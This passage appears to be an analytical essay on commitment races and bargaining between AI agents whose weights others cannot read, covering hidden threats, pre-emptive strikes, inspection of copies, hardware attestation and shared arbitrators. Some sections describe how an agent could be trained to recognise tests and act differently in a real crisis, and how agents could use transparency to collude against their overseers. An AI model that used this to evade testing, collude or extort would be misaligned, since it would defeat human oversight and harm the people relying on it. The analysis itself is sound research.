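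In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and cannot avoid a war. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If A and B are dividing 100 units of computing time and B can use no more than 50, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could have used twice as much. If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B has adopted Nash's, A will ask for 67 in good faith and B will punish A for bullying.

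Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone than people to racing to bind first because they can bind themselves by altering their code and, he thinks, will be believed much more easily. An opaque agent has only the first advantage. When a friend once told him during a board game, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move," he did not comply.

### Two bindings that nobody can see

Suppose each company in the data centre owns machines worth 10. Each agent demands the other's machines and threatens a shutdown, which would now lower each side's payoff by 100. The table lists A's payoff first.

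| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A insists | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

This is the game of chicken. If A visibly binds itself on Monday, B does best to yield on Tuesday, and A gains 10. If B cannot see A's binding, B's choice on Tuesday cannot depend on it. The two might as well have chosen at the same moment, so A gains nothing from binding first.

If nothing distinguishes A from B, then in the symmetric equilibrium each insists 10% of the time. An agent that insists gets 10 with 90% probability and −100 with 10% probability, for an average of −1, the same as yielding. They collide in 1% of encounters, so the chance of at least one collision in 100 encounters is 63%.

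That result assumes that each agent judges the other correctly. An agent that thinks its rival insists only 5% of the time expects 4.5 from insisting and −0.5 from yielding, so it always insists. If both agents make this mistake, they collide every time. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues more generally that a conflict that leaves everyone worse off can still have looked worth risking beforehand if the agents' preferences or priors were extreme enough.

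An agent has no reason to rush a binding that its rival cannot see, because binding early influences the rival no more than binding late, and an agent that waits may learn something. It need not bind at all, since an unbound agent can also insist at the deadline, and can still yield if it discovers at the last minute that its rival will not. If both agents understand that neither can see the other's bindings, neither gains by binding first, although they can still end up in conflict if both refuse to yield.

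Agents may race anyway if they expect others to see their bindings after a delay. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Haste makes such a delay more dangerous. Suppose verification takes a day, and each agent binds unless it has already seen that the other has. If each picks a random moment within 30 days, both bind about 7% of the time. If fear of coming second makes them choose a moment within the first two days, both bind 75% of the time. For opaque agents the delay could last for years, as it did for Kokotajlo's two systems. A new technique for reading weights might then reveal incompatible bindings that neither side can undo.

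### Striking before a rival binds

A target that fears its rival will bind itself can also strike first, before the rival can do so or carry out its threat. In the data centre, the target's company might cut the claimant off from the site's controls. Suppose such a strike always works but lowers the target's payoff by 5, because the two companies stop cooperating on other things. As before, the target loses 10 if it yields and 100 if it resists a bound claimant.

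If bindings are visible, the target can wait, then yield if it sees a binding and resist if it doesn't. A 40% chance of a binding then means an average loss of 4. Striking first is better only when the chance exceeds 50%.

If bindings are hidden, a target that waits will have to answer a demand without knowing whether the claimant is bound. If the chance of a binding is 5%, resisting loses the target 5 on average. Above 10%, the target does better to yield, which loses 10 for certain. Striking first, which loses 5, is therefore better than waiting once the chance of a binding exceeds 5%.

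| Chance that the rival binds | Average loss from waiting, visible bindings | Average loss from waiting, hidden bindings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 60% | 6 | 10 |

The target should strike when the loss from waiting is above 5. At 20%, waiting is much worse when bindings are hidden, because the target must also give in to the four in five claimants that are bluffing.

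A less reliable strike is less attractive. If it disables the rival 80% of the time, the thresholds rise to 62.5% for visible bindings and 6.25% for hidden ones. If it works less than half the time, striking is never worthwhile.

The strike may also come after the claimant has already bound itself. The claimant might then respond by shutting the site down, and a target that cannot see bindings cannot rule this out. The target never loses more than 10 by waiting, so striking is a mistake once the chance that the claimant is already bound exceeds 5%. To justify a strike, the target would have to believe that the claimant is fairly likely to bind itself soon but has almost certainly not done so yet. It is hard to see what evidence about an opaque agent would support both beliefs.

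Suspicion can lead to an attack even if neither agent means to bind itself. Suppose being struck would lower the claimant's payoff by 30, while striking first would lower it by 5 and prevent the target from striking. The claimant should then strike if it thinks the chance of being struck is above one in six. It may attack even if it doesn't want the target's machines, because it thinks the target is afraid of it.

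### Why hidden bindings are more frightening but rarer

A claimant that can bind itself visibly probably will, because doing so gains it 10. The comparison so far leaves this out by assuming that a claimant is equally likely to bind itself whether or not others can see. If bindings are visible, the chance that the claimant is bound may be close to 100%, and the target should then strike despite the higher threshold. A hidden binding rarely benefits the claimant, as in the one-time threat game. If only 3% of claimants are bound, because of faults in training, the target should not strike even though the threshold is as low as 5%.

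With these numbers, opacity thus makes each suspected binding ten times as dangerous to a target that resists or waits, at least while bindings are uncommon. But it also gives agents less reason to bind. Opacity prevents a strike if it reduces the share of bound claimants from 60% to 4%, but causes one if it reduces the share from 40% to 8%.

Agents that bind themselves only to influence a target will mostly stop when nobody can see the commitment, but agents with other reasons will continue. For example, the Soviet Union built Perimeter largely for its own reassurance, and Kokotajlo's two systems wanted to protect themselves from bullies. An agent might also bind itself because it wrongly believes others can read its weights.

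The target also acts on its own estimate of the threat, which may be far too high. Only by resisting can it find out, because striking leaves it unsure whether the claimant would have bound itself, and a target that yields never learns whether the claimant was bluffing. Agents that start with exaggerated fears may therefore keep attacking or giving in without seeing any evidence against those fears.

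A target could instead make the threatened act less harmful. With a backup site, it might lose 40 rather than 100 in a shutdown. It would then have no reason to strike unless the chance of a hidden binding exceeded 12.5%. No bargaining policy will deter faults in training, and a backup seems a better precaution against them than an attack.

### Being predicted instead of being seen

Kokotajlo adds that "first" in a commitment race does not refer to clock time. An agent responds to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, and it can learn about them by reasoning as well as by observation. A target might work out that an agent like the claimant would have bound itself, and yield without seeing the weights. The claimant's decision would then influence the target through the target's prediction of it.

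Some writers on AI apply this idea to acausal bargaining, in which agents cannot communicate and respond only to their predictions of one another. Kokotajlo's impression is that many others observe an agent's thoughts in this setting, so the agent cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. His account depends on the observers being able to follow the agent's thoughts.

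The prediction must also track what this particular agent decides. If the target knows only that 3% of agents built on the claimant's model are bound, that figure is a prior, and nothing the claimant does will change it. If the target can instead run a copy of the claimant through the same negotiation, and the copy makes the same decision as the original nine times in ten, then a claimant that decides to bind itself changes what the target is likely to expect. The prediction works like a test with a 10% error rate. In the earlier threat game, such a test could sustain a binding only if it was wrong less than one time in seven, so a prediction would have to be right more than about 86% of the time.

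Opacity makes such accuracy hard to reach. A target cannot run the claimant without its weights, and even with them it would still need the claimant's instructions, its memory and everything others have told it. Leskelä expects that anyone judging the honesty of a very complex agent would have to rely partly on outward signs, such as its origins and history and slight inconsistencies in its behaviour. Evidence about origins is mostly about a type of agent, so it would be the same whether or not the claimant had recently edited itself.

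Copies of one model are in a better position because each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. If two copies in the chicken game are certain to choose alike, they will either both insist and lose 100 or both yield and lose nothing, so they should yield. But copies with different instructions or memories might choose differently, and agents from different developers may not think alike in the first place. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to have decision procedures similar enough to lead them to fair demands when they commit under uncertainty.

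### A policy of never giving in

The target could also bind itself to refuse every threat, whatever the consequences. A claimant that knows this and responds to incentives would not threaten the target, because it would gain nothing.

Some claimants do not respond to incentives, because a fault bound them or because they bound themselves before they heard of the target's policy. Suppose bindings are visible and a target known to give in would face 100 bound claimants, 95 who bound themselves because they expected to win and five who would have been bound anyway. If the target always gives in, it loses 10 on each claimant, or 1,000 in total. If it always refuses, it deters the 95 and loses 100 on each of the other five, or 500 in total. The two policies lose the same amount if ten of the 100 cannot be deterred, and giving in loses less if more than ten cannot be.

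A target needs such a policy less when bindings are hidden. If it believes that fewer than one claimant in ten is bound, refusing is already its best choice, so it doesn't need to bind itself to refuse. The policy makes a difference only when the target believes the share is higher. Refusing then loses more than giving in, unless the policy deters enough claimants from binding themselves, which it can do only if they know about it.

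The claimant has as much trouble verifying the target's policy of never giving in as the target has verifying the threat. A target can say "I never give in" as easily as a claimant can say "I am bound", and a target that would give in at the last moment has good reason to say it. A claimant that doubts the message may bind itself anyway. If the target was telling the truth, the two are then in a game of chicken in which neither will yield, with neither able to verify the other's commitment.

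A record of refusals helps somewhat, but much of it may be uninformative. A target that has turned down 50 bluffers may have guessed each time that the claimant was bluffing. A refusal that led to a real shutdown is better evidence, and the target lost 100 by refusing.

A milder policy is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. In the earlier dispute over computing time, B thinks 50 units each is fair and A asks for 67. If B agrees slightly less than three times in four, A averages slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. But A may sincerely believe that 67 is fair and keep asking, and then they fail to agree slightly more than a quarter of the time.

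It is also controversial whether refusing is rational once the claimant has made the threat and the target knows that the claimant will carry it out. The target then loses 90 more by refusing than by giving in. Supporters of functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reply that an agent should choose the general way of deciding that works best, given that others predict it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee who reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal explains why the theory has struggled to gain acceptance among academic philosophers and why the referee thinks it is wrong. Developers and AI agents may well disagree about it too, so a claimant cannot assume that its target refuses on principle.

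### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

An obvious objection to Kokotajlo is that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves would foresee the collision. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, develops this objection into a method. It argues that an agent has no need to hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes provided it does not look at the other side's commitment before settling its own.

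The post also proposes a commitment under which small mistakes cause fairly small losses. Two agents divide a pie, and each secretly commits to demanding a share. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each agent destroys whatever the other holds beyond the share it had meant to leave. It then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. More generally, if both demand *d* points more than half, each ends up with 50 − 3*d* percent, or nothing once that reaches zero. At 60%, the demand in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, each would keep only 20%, which is a large loss but still better than mutual ruin.

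Within days, the post's author had become less confident. The author worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. A second problem looked potentially fatal, because an agent could do better by adding an exception under which it yields to any rival that made itself immovable before learning of the exception. If enough agents add this exception, agents will again benefit from becoming immovable. The author still thinks the method might keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

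Kokotajlo replies that the wish to influence others pushes agents to commit sooner, while they still know too little to choose well. He compares this to a centipede game, in which players would all gain by waiting but each is tempted to move early. He is not certain that the problem is big. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds common arguments for this overconfident. He thinks agents can avoid overlooking basic contingencies by making their commitments conditional. They would still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on the other side's, so they could end up making incompatible demands.

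The optimists have a strong case that opaque agents will not rush to bind themselves. These agents can easily follow the rule against looking at each other's commitments, because they cannot see them, and binding early brings no advantage. The optimists have a weaker case that the agents' commitments will be compatible. Each agent has to guess what the other will regard as reasonable, and more intelligence does not guarantee that they will guess alike.

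### Incompatible demands and a less destructive way to fail

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems will lock their successors into incompatible demands. It considers a simple remedy: each agent demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each agent might stick with an unconditional demand for fear that the other would exploit a conditional one by demanding more.

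The center's own proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents keep their original demands and don't have to agree on a fair division, but they arrange for a failed negotiation to do less damage. In one version, called a renegotiation program, the agent follows its original plan unless that plan leads to conflict. It then proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the other agent's proposal matches.

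In the data centre, the two agents might agree that if both insist, they will disconnect only the disputed machines. Suppose a collision then lowers each side's payoff by 20 instead of 100. If each still insists 10% of the time, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.2. However, a milder collision makes insisting more tempting. If the agents adjust, then in the new equilibrium each insists half the time, they collide in a quarter of encounters, and the average loss rises to 5. To get the smaller loss, the agents have to keep bargaining as if a collision would still mean a shutdown.

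The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. That is difficult for an opaque agent to prove, because it would have to show what it would have demanded without a fallback. The center lists verifying such counterfactuals among the assumptions it wants to relax or understand better. It also points out that two agents may prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one.

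The fallback may be easier to arrange than the restraint. When two opaque agents collide, both prefer losing 20 to losing 100, and neither needs to have seen the other's fallback in advance. But each must have allowed for the fallback before binding itself. An agent bound to shut the site down without exception cannot accept the better outcome, even if its rival offers it.

Surrogate goals, which are decoys that draw threats away from what an agent really cares about, are another kind of safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. A developer could accidentally rule them out by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, since a war between AI systems might leave no humans to ask. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone.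 But if outsiders cannot inspect the agent's weights, they would struggle to tell whether a change made under this exception was really a surrogate goal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. The center expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because the systems or the people supervising them could close off the option by mistake. The center says in its *Summer Update 2026* that it has posted a brief report on first tests of whether current models are willing to make such mistakes. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a procedure for further tests and roughly describes which answers would be unambiguously bad. According to the April agenda,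 researchers at the center have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with substantial context. They expect clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they do not know how well results from today's models will apply to later ones.

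## Letting a rival inspect a copy of the agent

Outsiders who cannot read an agent's weights cannot tell a surrogate goal from any other change to the agent, or a real commitment from a bluff. An AI claimant could give the target a copy of itself, which is evidence no human negotiator can offer. The target could question the copy and refuse its demands as often as it liked before answering the original.

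Inspecting a copy would show the rival whether the agent will keep its commitment if the copy were genuine, the rival could work out what it would do, and the original stayed the same until the deadline. At present, an agent built on a large language model can't guarantee any of these conditions.

### What full transparency would make possible

Theorists began with programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which two players each submit such a program to play for them. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

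In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without programs both defect. If both players submit Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

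This program would defect against a rival whose code differed by a single space. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is high enough. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement. The statement that both copies cooperate meets this condition, because each copy cooperates when it finds a proof.

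Bargainers may also have secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first offers a division without knowing how strong the second's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong opponent fights. The second country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country won't attack a site at random, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help, but after an inspection it would know which site to attack. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, still receives the low offer, and fights.

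DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that reveal their private information only to programs that will do the same and keep to an agreed outcome. If a program departs from this arrangement, the others punish it and tell it nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. They present this as an ideal, since neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough to achieve it.

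### Whether the copy is the agent that will act

A bluffer could train a stubborn copy for the target to inspect and leave an ordinary agent in charge of the data centre. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent which shares its code must still show that the code governs its behaviour.

Hardware attestation is meant to show that the copy matches the running agent. The claimant runs in a protected area of a chip, which computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it. The target computes the fingerprint of its copy, and if the two match, the copy and the running agent came from the same files. Schlegel and Sun report that this protection slows recent Nvidia chips by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models.

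The target then has to trust the chip. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agents, points out that an attestation depends on the manufacturer's honesty. Researchers have also broken the protection on some Intel chips through side channels, such as the timing of memory access. A claimant whose company owns the machine would have plenty of opportunity to try the same.

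Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, so it could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. But one system that Xia and colleagues describe takes almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Another takes 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 8 billion, so proving a reply of 200 tokens would take over eight hours. A faster method accepts every answer unless somebody challenges it within a set period, but the challenge could come after the answer has already shut down the site. Xia and colleagues conclude that no current method gives strong enough guarantees for language models that act on their own when the stakes are high.

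Even a flawless attestation covers only the machine that produced it. It doesn't prove that the agent on that machine controls the breaker, or that no other agent can cancel the shutdown. The claimant's company could keep an unbound version offline and start it at five to midnight. To rule this out, the target would have to inspect the site's wiring and credentials as well as the agent.

### Why tests say little about a real crisis

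Suppose the copy is genuine. The target cannot find the threat by reading billions of weights, so it runs tests. It refuses the demand 1,000 times, and each time the copy shuts down a simulated site. If the real refusal were like the tests, the target could be about 95% confident that the chance of the agent backing down was below 0.3%.

However, the agent may be able to tell a real refusal from a test. A company that is bluffing could train its agent to carry out every threat unless it receives a message with the company's digital signature. The target cannot forge the signature, so its tests would not reveal the exception. If the target really refused, the company would send the message and the agent would back down.

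Duclaux and colleagues state the general problem in terms of undetectable deviations. A player has these if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this, the equilibria without randomising have the same outcomes as in the original game. Testing, one of their examples, can deter an agent from cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones, because it can do as it likes on any input the tests leave out.

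Developers can compare an agent's test results on ordinary work with how it behaves in use. If an agent passes its tests on handling refunds and then misbehaves, customers will soon complain. A threat that works is never carried out, so everyday use doesn't show whether the agent would have carried it out. The target would also have to imitate the news reports, messages from the agent's owner and machine readings that a real crisis would bring, and the agent could tell from one inconsistent detail that it was in a test.

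Tests might reveal that a sincere claimant's retraining had failed, or that the claimant would shut the site down even after the target complied. They are least useful against an agent designed to defeat them, which is the kind a target has most reason to fear.

One remedy is to make the real event look like a test, as DiGiovanni and Clifton do in a version of their scheme where programs simulate each other. They hide from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is running, because a program that knew could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game. Likewise, the claimant could receive 100 refusals through the same sealed channel, only one of them real. It would then have to negotiate without a clock, outside news or contact with its owner. A company with a data centre at stake might not accept those conditions.

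### How much partial information helps

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated agents with partial information about each other, using eight simple programs and the prisoner's dilemma described above. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated only if the probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was high enough.

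The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence, removing 47% of the uncertainty was not enough, and every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared. In simulations where the more successful programs became more common, every population then reached full cooperation. When programs required only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough if the information was about the programs' behaviour, or 7% if it was about the text of their code, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

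If real agents behaved like this, better inspection might make no difference for years and then suddenly matter a lot. But the programs chose from a known list of eight, and a target has no list of the agents it might face. The results for two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved mathematical question about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. They describe their programs as toys and say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

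### Handing over a program short enough to read

The claimant could give control of the breaker to a short program and let the target read it. The program might shut the site down at midnight unless the target had handed over its machines. The target would then have to understand perhaps 20 lines of code instead of the claimant's weights.

Language models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the comments and informative class names were removed, and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that made random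 choices.

In the earlier threat game, a test could sustain a binding only if it was wrong less than one time in seven. If o4-mini's errors were equally common in both directions, it would barely meet this standard on the clearer code and miss it on the scrambled code. A bound claimant would therefore want its program to be easy to read, and the target should be suspicious of a program that is hard to read. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. For a program this simple, the target could also just run it, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determined the right answers.

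They also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read the opponent's latest program and write a new one. They told some agents to deceive where it helped, and only those agents regularly used feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and afterwards relied more on the history of play, which a target that faces a threat only once does not have.

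Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assume perfect transparency, so the programs the agents submitted were the ones that made the moves. In the data centre, the target would have to confirm that the short program controls the breaker and that the claimant cannot override it. A short program is also bad at judging complicated conditions. It can check whether a machine's ownership record has changed, but not whether the target has handed over a machine in working order.

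### Changes after the inspection

A rival may inspect the agent and find that it is bound, but the agent's company could retrain it or restore an old version within hours. Schlegel and Sun note that the same problem arises for programs that inspect each other's code, because a player may modify its code after the inspection.

Repeated attestation would help. If the chip reported the fingerprint of the weights every minute, the target would notice any replacement. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, which change throughout a negotiation. The fingerprint could cover the instructions, and the owner could agree to freeze them, but the agent has to update its memory to follow the negotiation. A message one minute before midnight might therefore change its decision without changing its weights.

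A shared arbitrator could host the agent on its own machines, examine it on the target's behalf and reject any update until the deadline had passed. In Leskelä's version, the agents build the arbitrator together so that none of them can secretly bias it. The arbitrator would need to grow as the agents improved, because it would have to stay far more capable than they are. She also describes a less demanding arrangement without a central judge. If A can read B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, B can vouch for each to the other.

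The arbitrator may have reasons to lie. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that an agent could bribe a mediator to misreport its parameters, and that the mediator would run no risk if no single agent could prove the fraud. In the data centre, a false certificate is worth 10 to an agent that claims to be bound but isn't, so that agent could offer the arbitrator almost 10. Sun and colleagues favour using cryptography to spread trust across many parties, but this brings back the long computing times.

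### What a refusal reveals

A refusal to be inspected is weak evidence about an agent unless inspection is easy and reliable. In that case, an agent that really has bound itself has every reason to agree, so a refusal suggests that it is bluffing.

Suppose 20 claimants in 100 are bound. Without inspection, the target yields to all 100, losing 10 each time, because 20% is above its threshold of 10%. Now suppose bound claimants can prove their binding 90% of the time and unbound ones never can. Eighteen claimants provide proof. Of the other 82, two are bound, or about 2.4%, which is below the threshold. The target should therefore yield to the 18 and resist everyone else. Its average loss falls from 10 to 3.8, although two of the 100 encounters end in a shutdown.

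Economists call a stronger form of this effect unraveling. Those with the most favourable facts disclose them, which makes everyone who stays silent look worse. The best of the remaining group then disclose too, and eventually people treat silence as an admission. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that unraveling can fail if disclosure is costly or if others aren't sure the silent party can disclose. Their example of the two countries shows that it can also fail when the inspection would also reveal a weak point.

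### Honest reasons to refuse

A rival that inspected a copy of an AI agent could find passwords, customers' data and the lowest offer the agent's company would accept. Sun and colleagues expect some agents to withhold their weights for privacy or commercial reasons. The weights may be the most valuable thing a developer owns, and a rival that had them could run the model for its own purposes.

The copy would also help the target attack the original. The target could privately test millions of messages on the copy until it found one that made the copy cancel the shutdown, then send it to the original. Inspection might therefore let the target undo a real commitment.

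If such concerns keep half of the claimants that could prove they are bound from cooperating, only nine of the 20 bound claimants provide proof. The other 11 are among the 91 claimants without proof, so each of those 91 has about a 12% chance of being bound. The target should then yield to all 91 again, including the 80 bluffers. Bluffers therefore benefit when honest agents have good reasons to refuse inspection, and they can give the same reasons themselves.

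DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest using a secure box to protect secrets. Each agent places a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what both sides' conditions allow, and if one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Schlegel and Sun propose a similar use of trusted hardware for selling information. A buyer wants to examine information before paying for it, but has no need to pay once they have seen it. An AI buyer could examine the information inside the hardware and then provably forget it if there was no sale.

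The agents would still have to trust the box, which depends on the same hardware or cryptography as an attestation. The copies inside would also have to understand each other, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could read each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

### Proof also strengthens threats

The target's average loss falls from 10 to 3.8 only if the share of bound claimants stays at 20%. But reliable proof gives claimants a reason to bind themselves. If the target resists anyone without proof, a claimant that binds itself gains 10 when the proof works, which is nine times in ten, and loses 50 when it fails, for an average gain of 4. An unbound claimant gets nothing. Binding is therefore worthwhile as long as the proof works more than five times in six.

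More claimants will therefore bind themselves. If 60 in 100 do, six of them will fail to prove it. Along with the 40 unbound claimants, that makes 46 without proof, of whom 13% are bound, so the target yields to everyone and loses 10 each time, as it did before inspection was possible. Proof this reliable also rules out the equilibrium in which no claimant binds itself and the target always resists, unless the target can avoid looking at the proof.

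DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't exclude extortion either. It covers any feasible outcome that is no worse for an agent than the punishment others could impose. In the data centre, this includes the target handing over its machines because it can read in the claimant's code that the site will otherwise go down. Duclaux and colleagues warn that agents assigned to check each other's work could use transparency to collude against the people overseeing them. They suggest that designers may need to control how much these agents can learn about one another.

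Weak evidence may also help threats more than agreements. The target gives in to a threat if it thinks the chance of a real binding is above 10%. Suppose the claimant instead offers a deal in which the target gains 10 if the claimant keeps its word and loses 100 if the claimant cheats. The target should accept only if it is more than 91% confident that the claimant will keep its word. If an inspection left the target 50% confident, it would give in to the threat but should reject the deal. The target would need less confidence if it had less to lose, but many valuable agreements involve large risks.

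An arbitrator could refuse to certify threats. Leskelä hopes that agents would agree on minimal rules against using a shared arbitrator for extortion, since extortion leaves them worse off on average. She notes that human institutions have similar limits: a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But the arbitrator would have to distinguish extortion from legitimate deterrence, and the same shutdown program could serve either purpose. The arbitrator also couldn't stop a claimant from making a threat credible without it, for example by wiring a timer to the breaker and letting the target's engineers inspect the setup.
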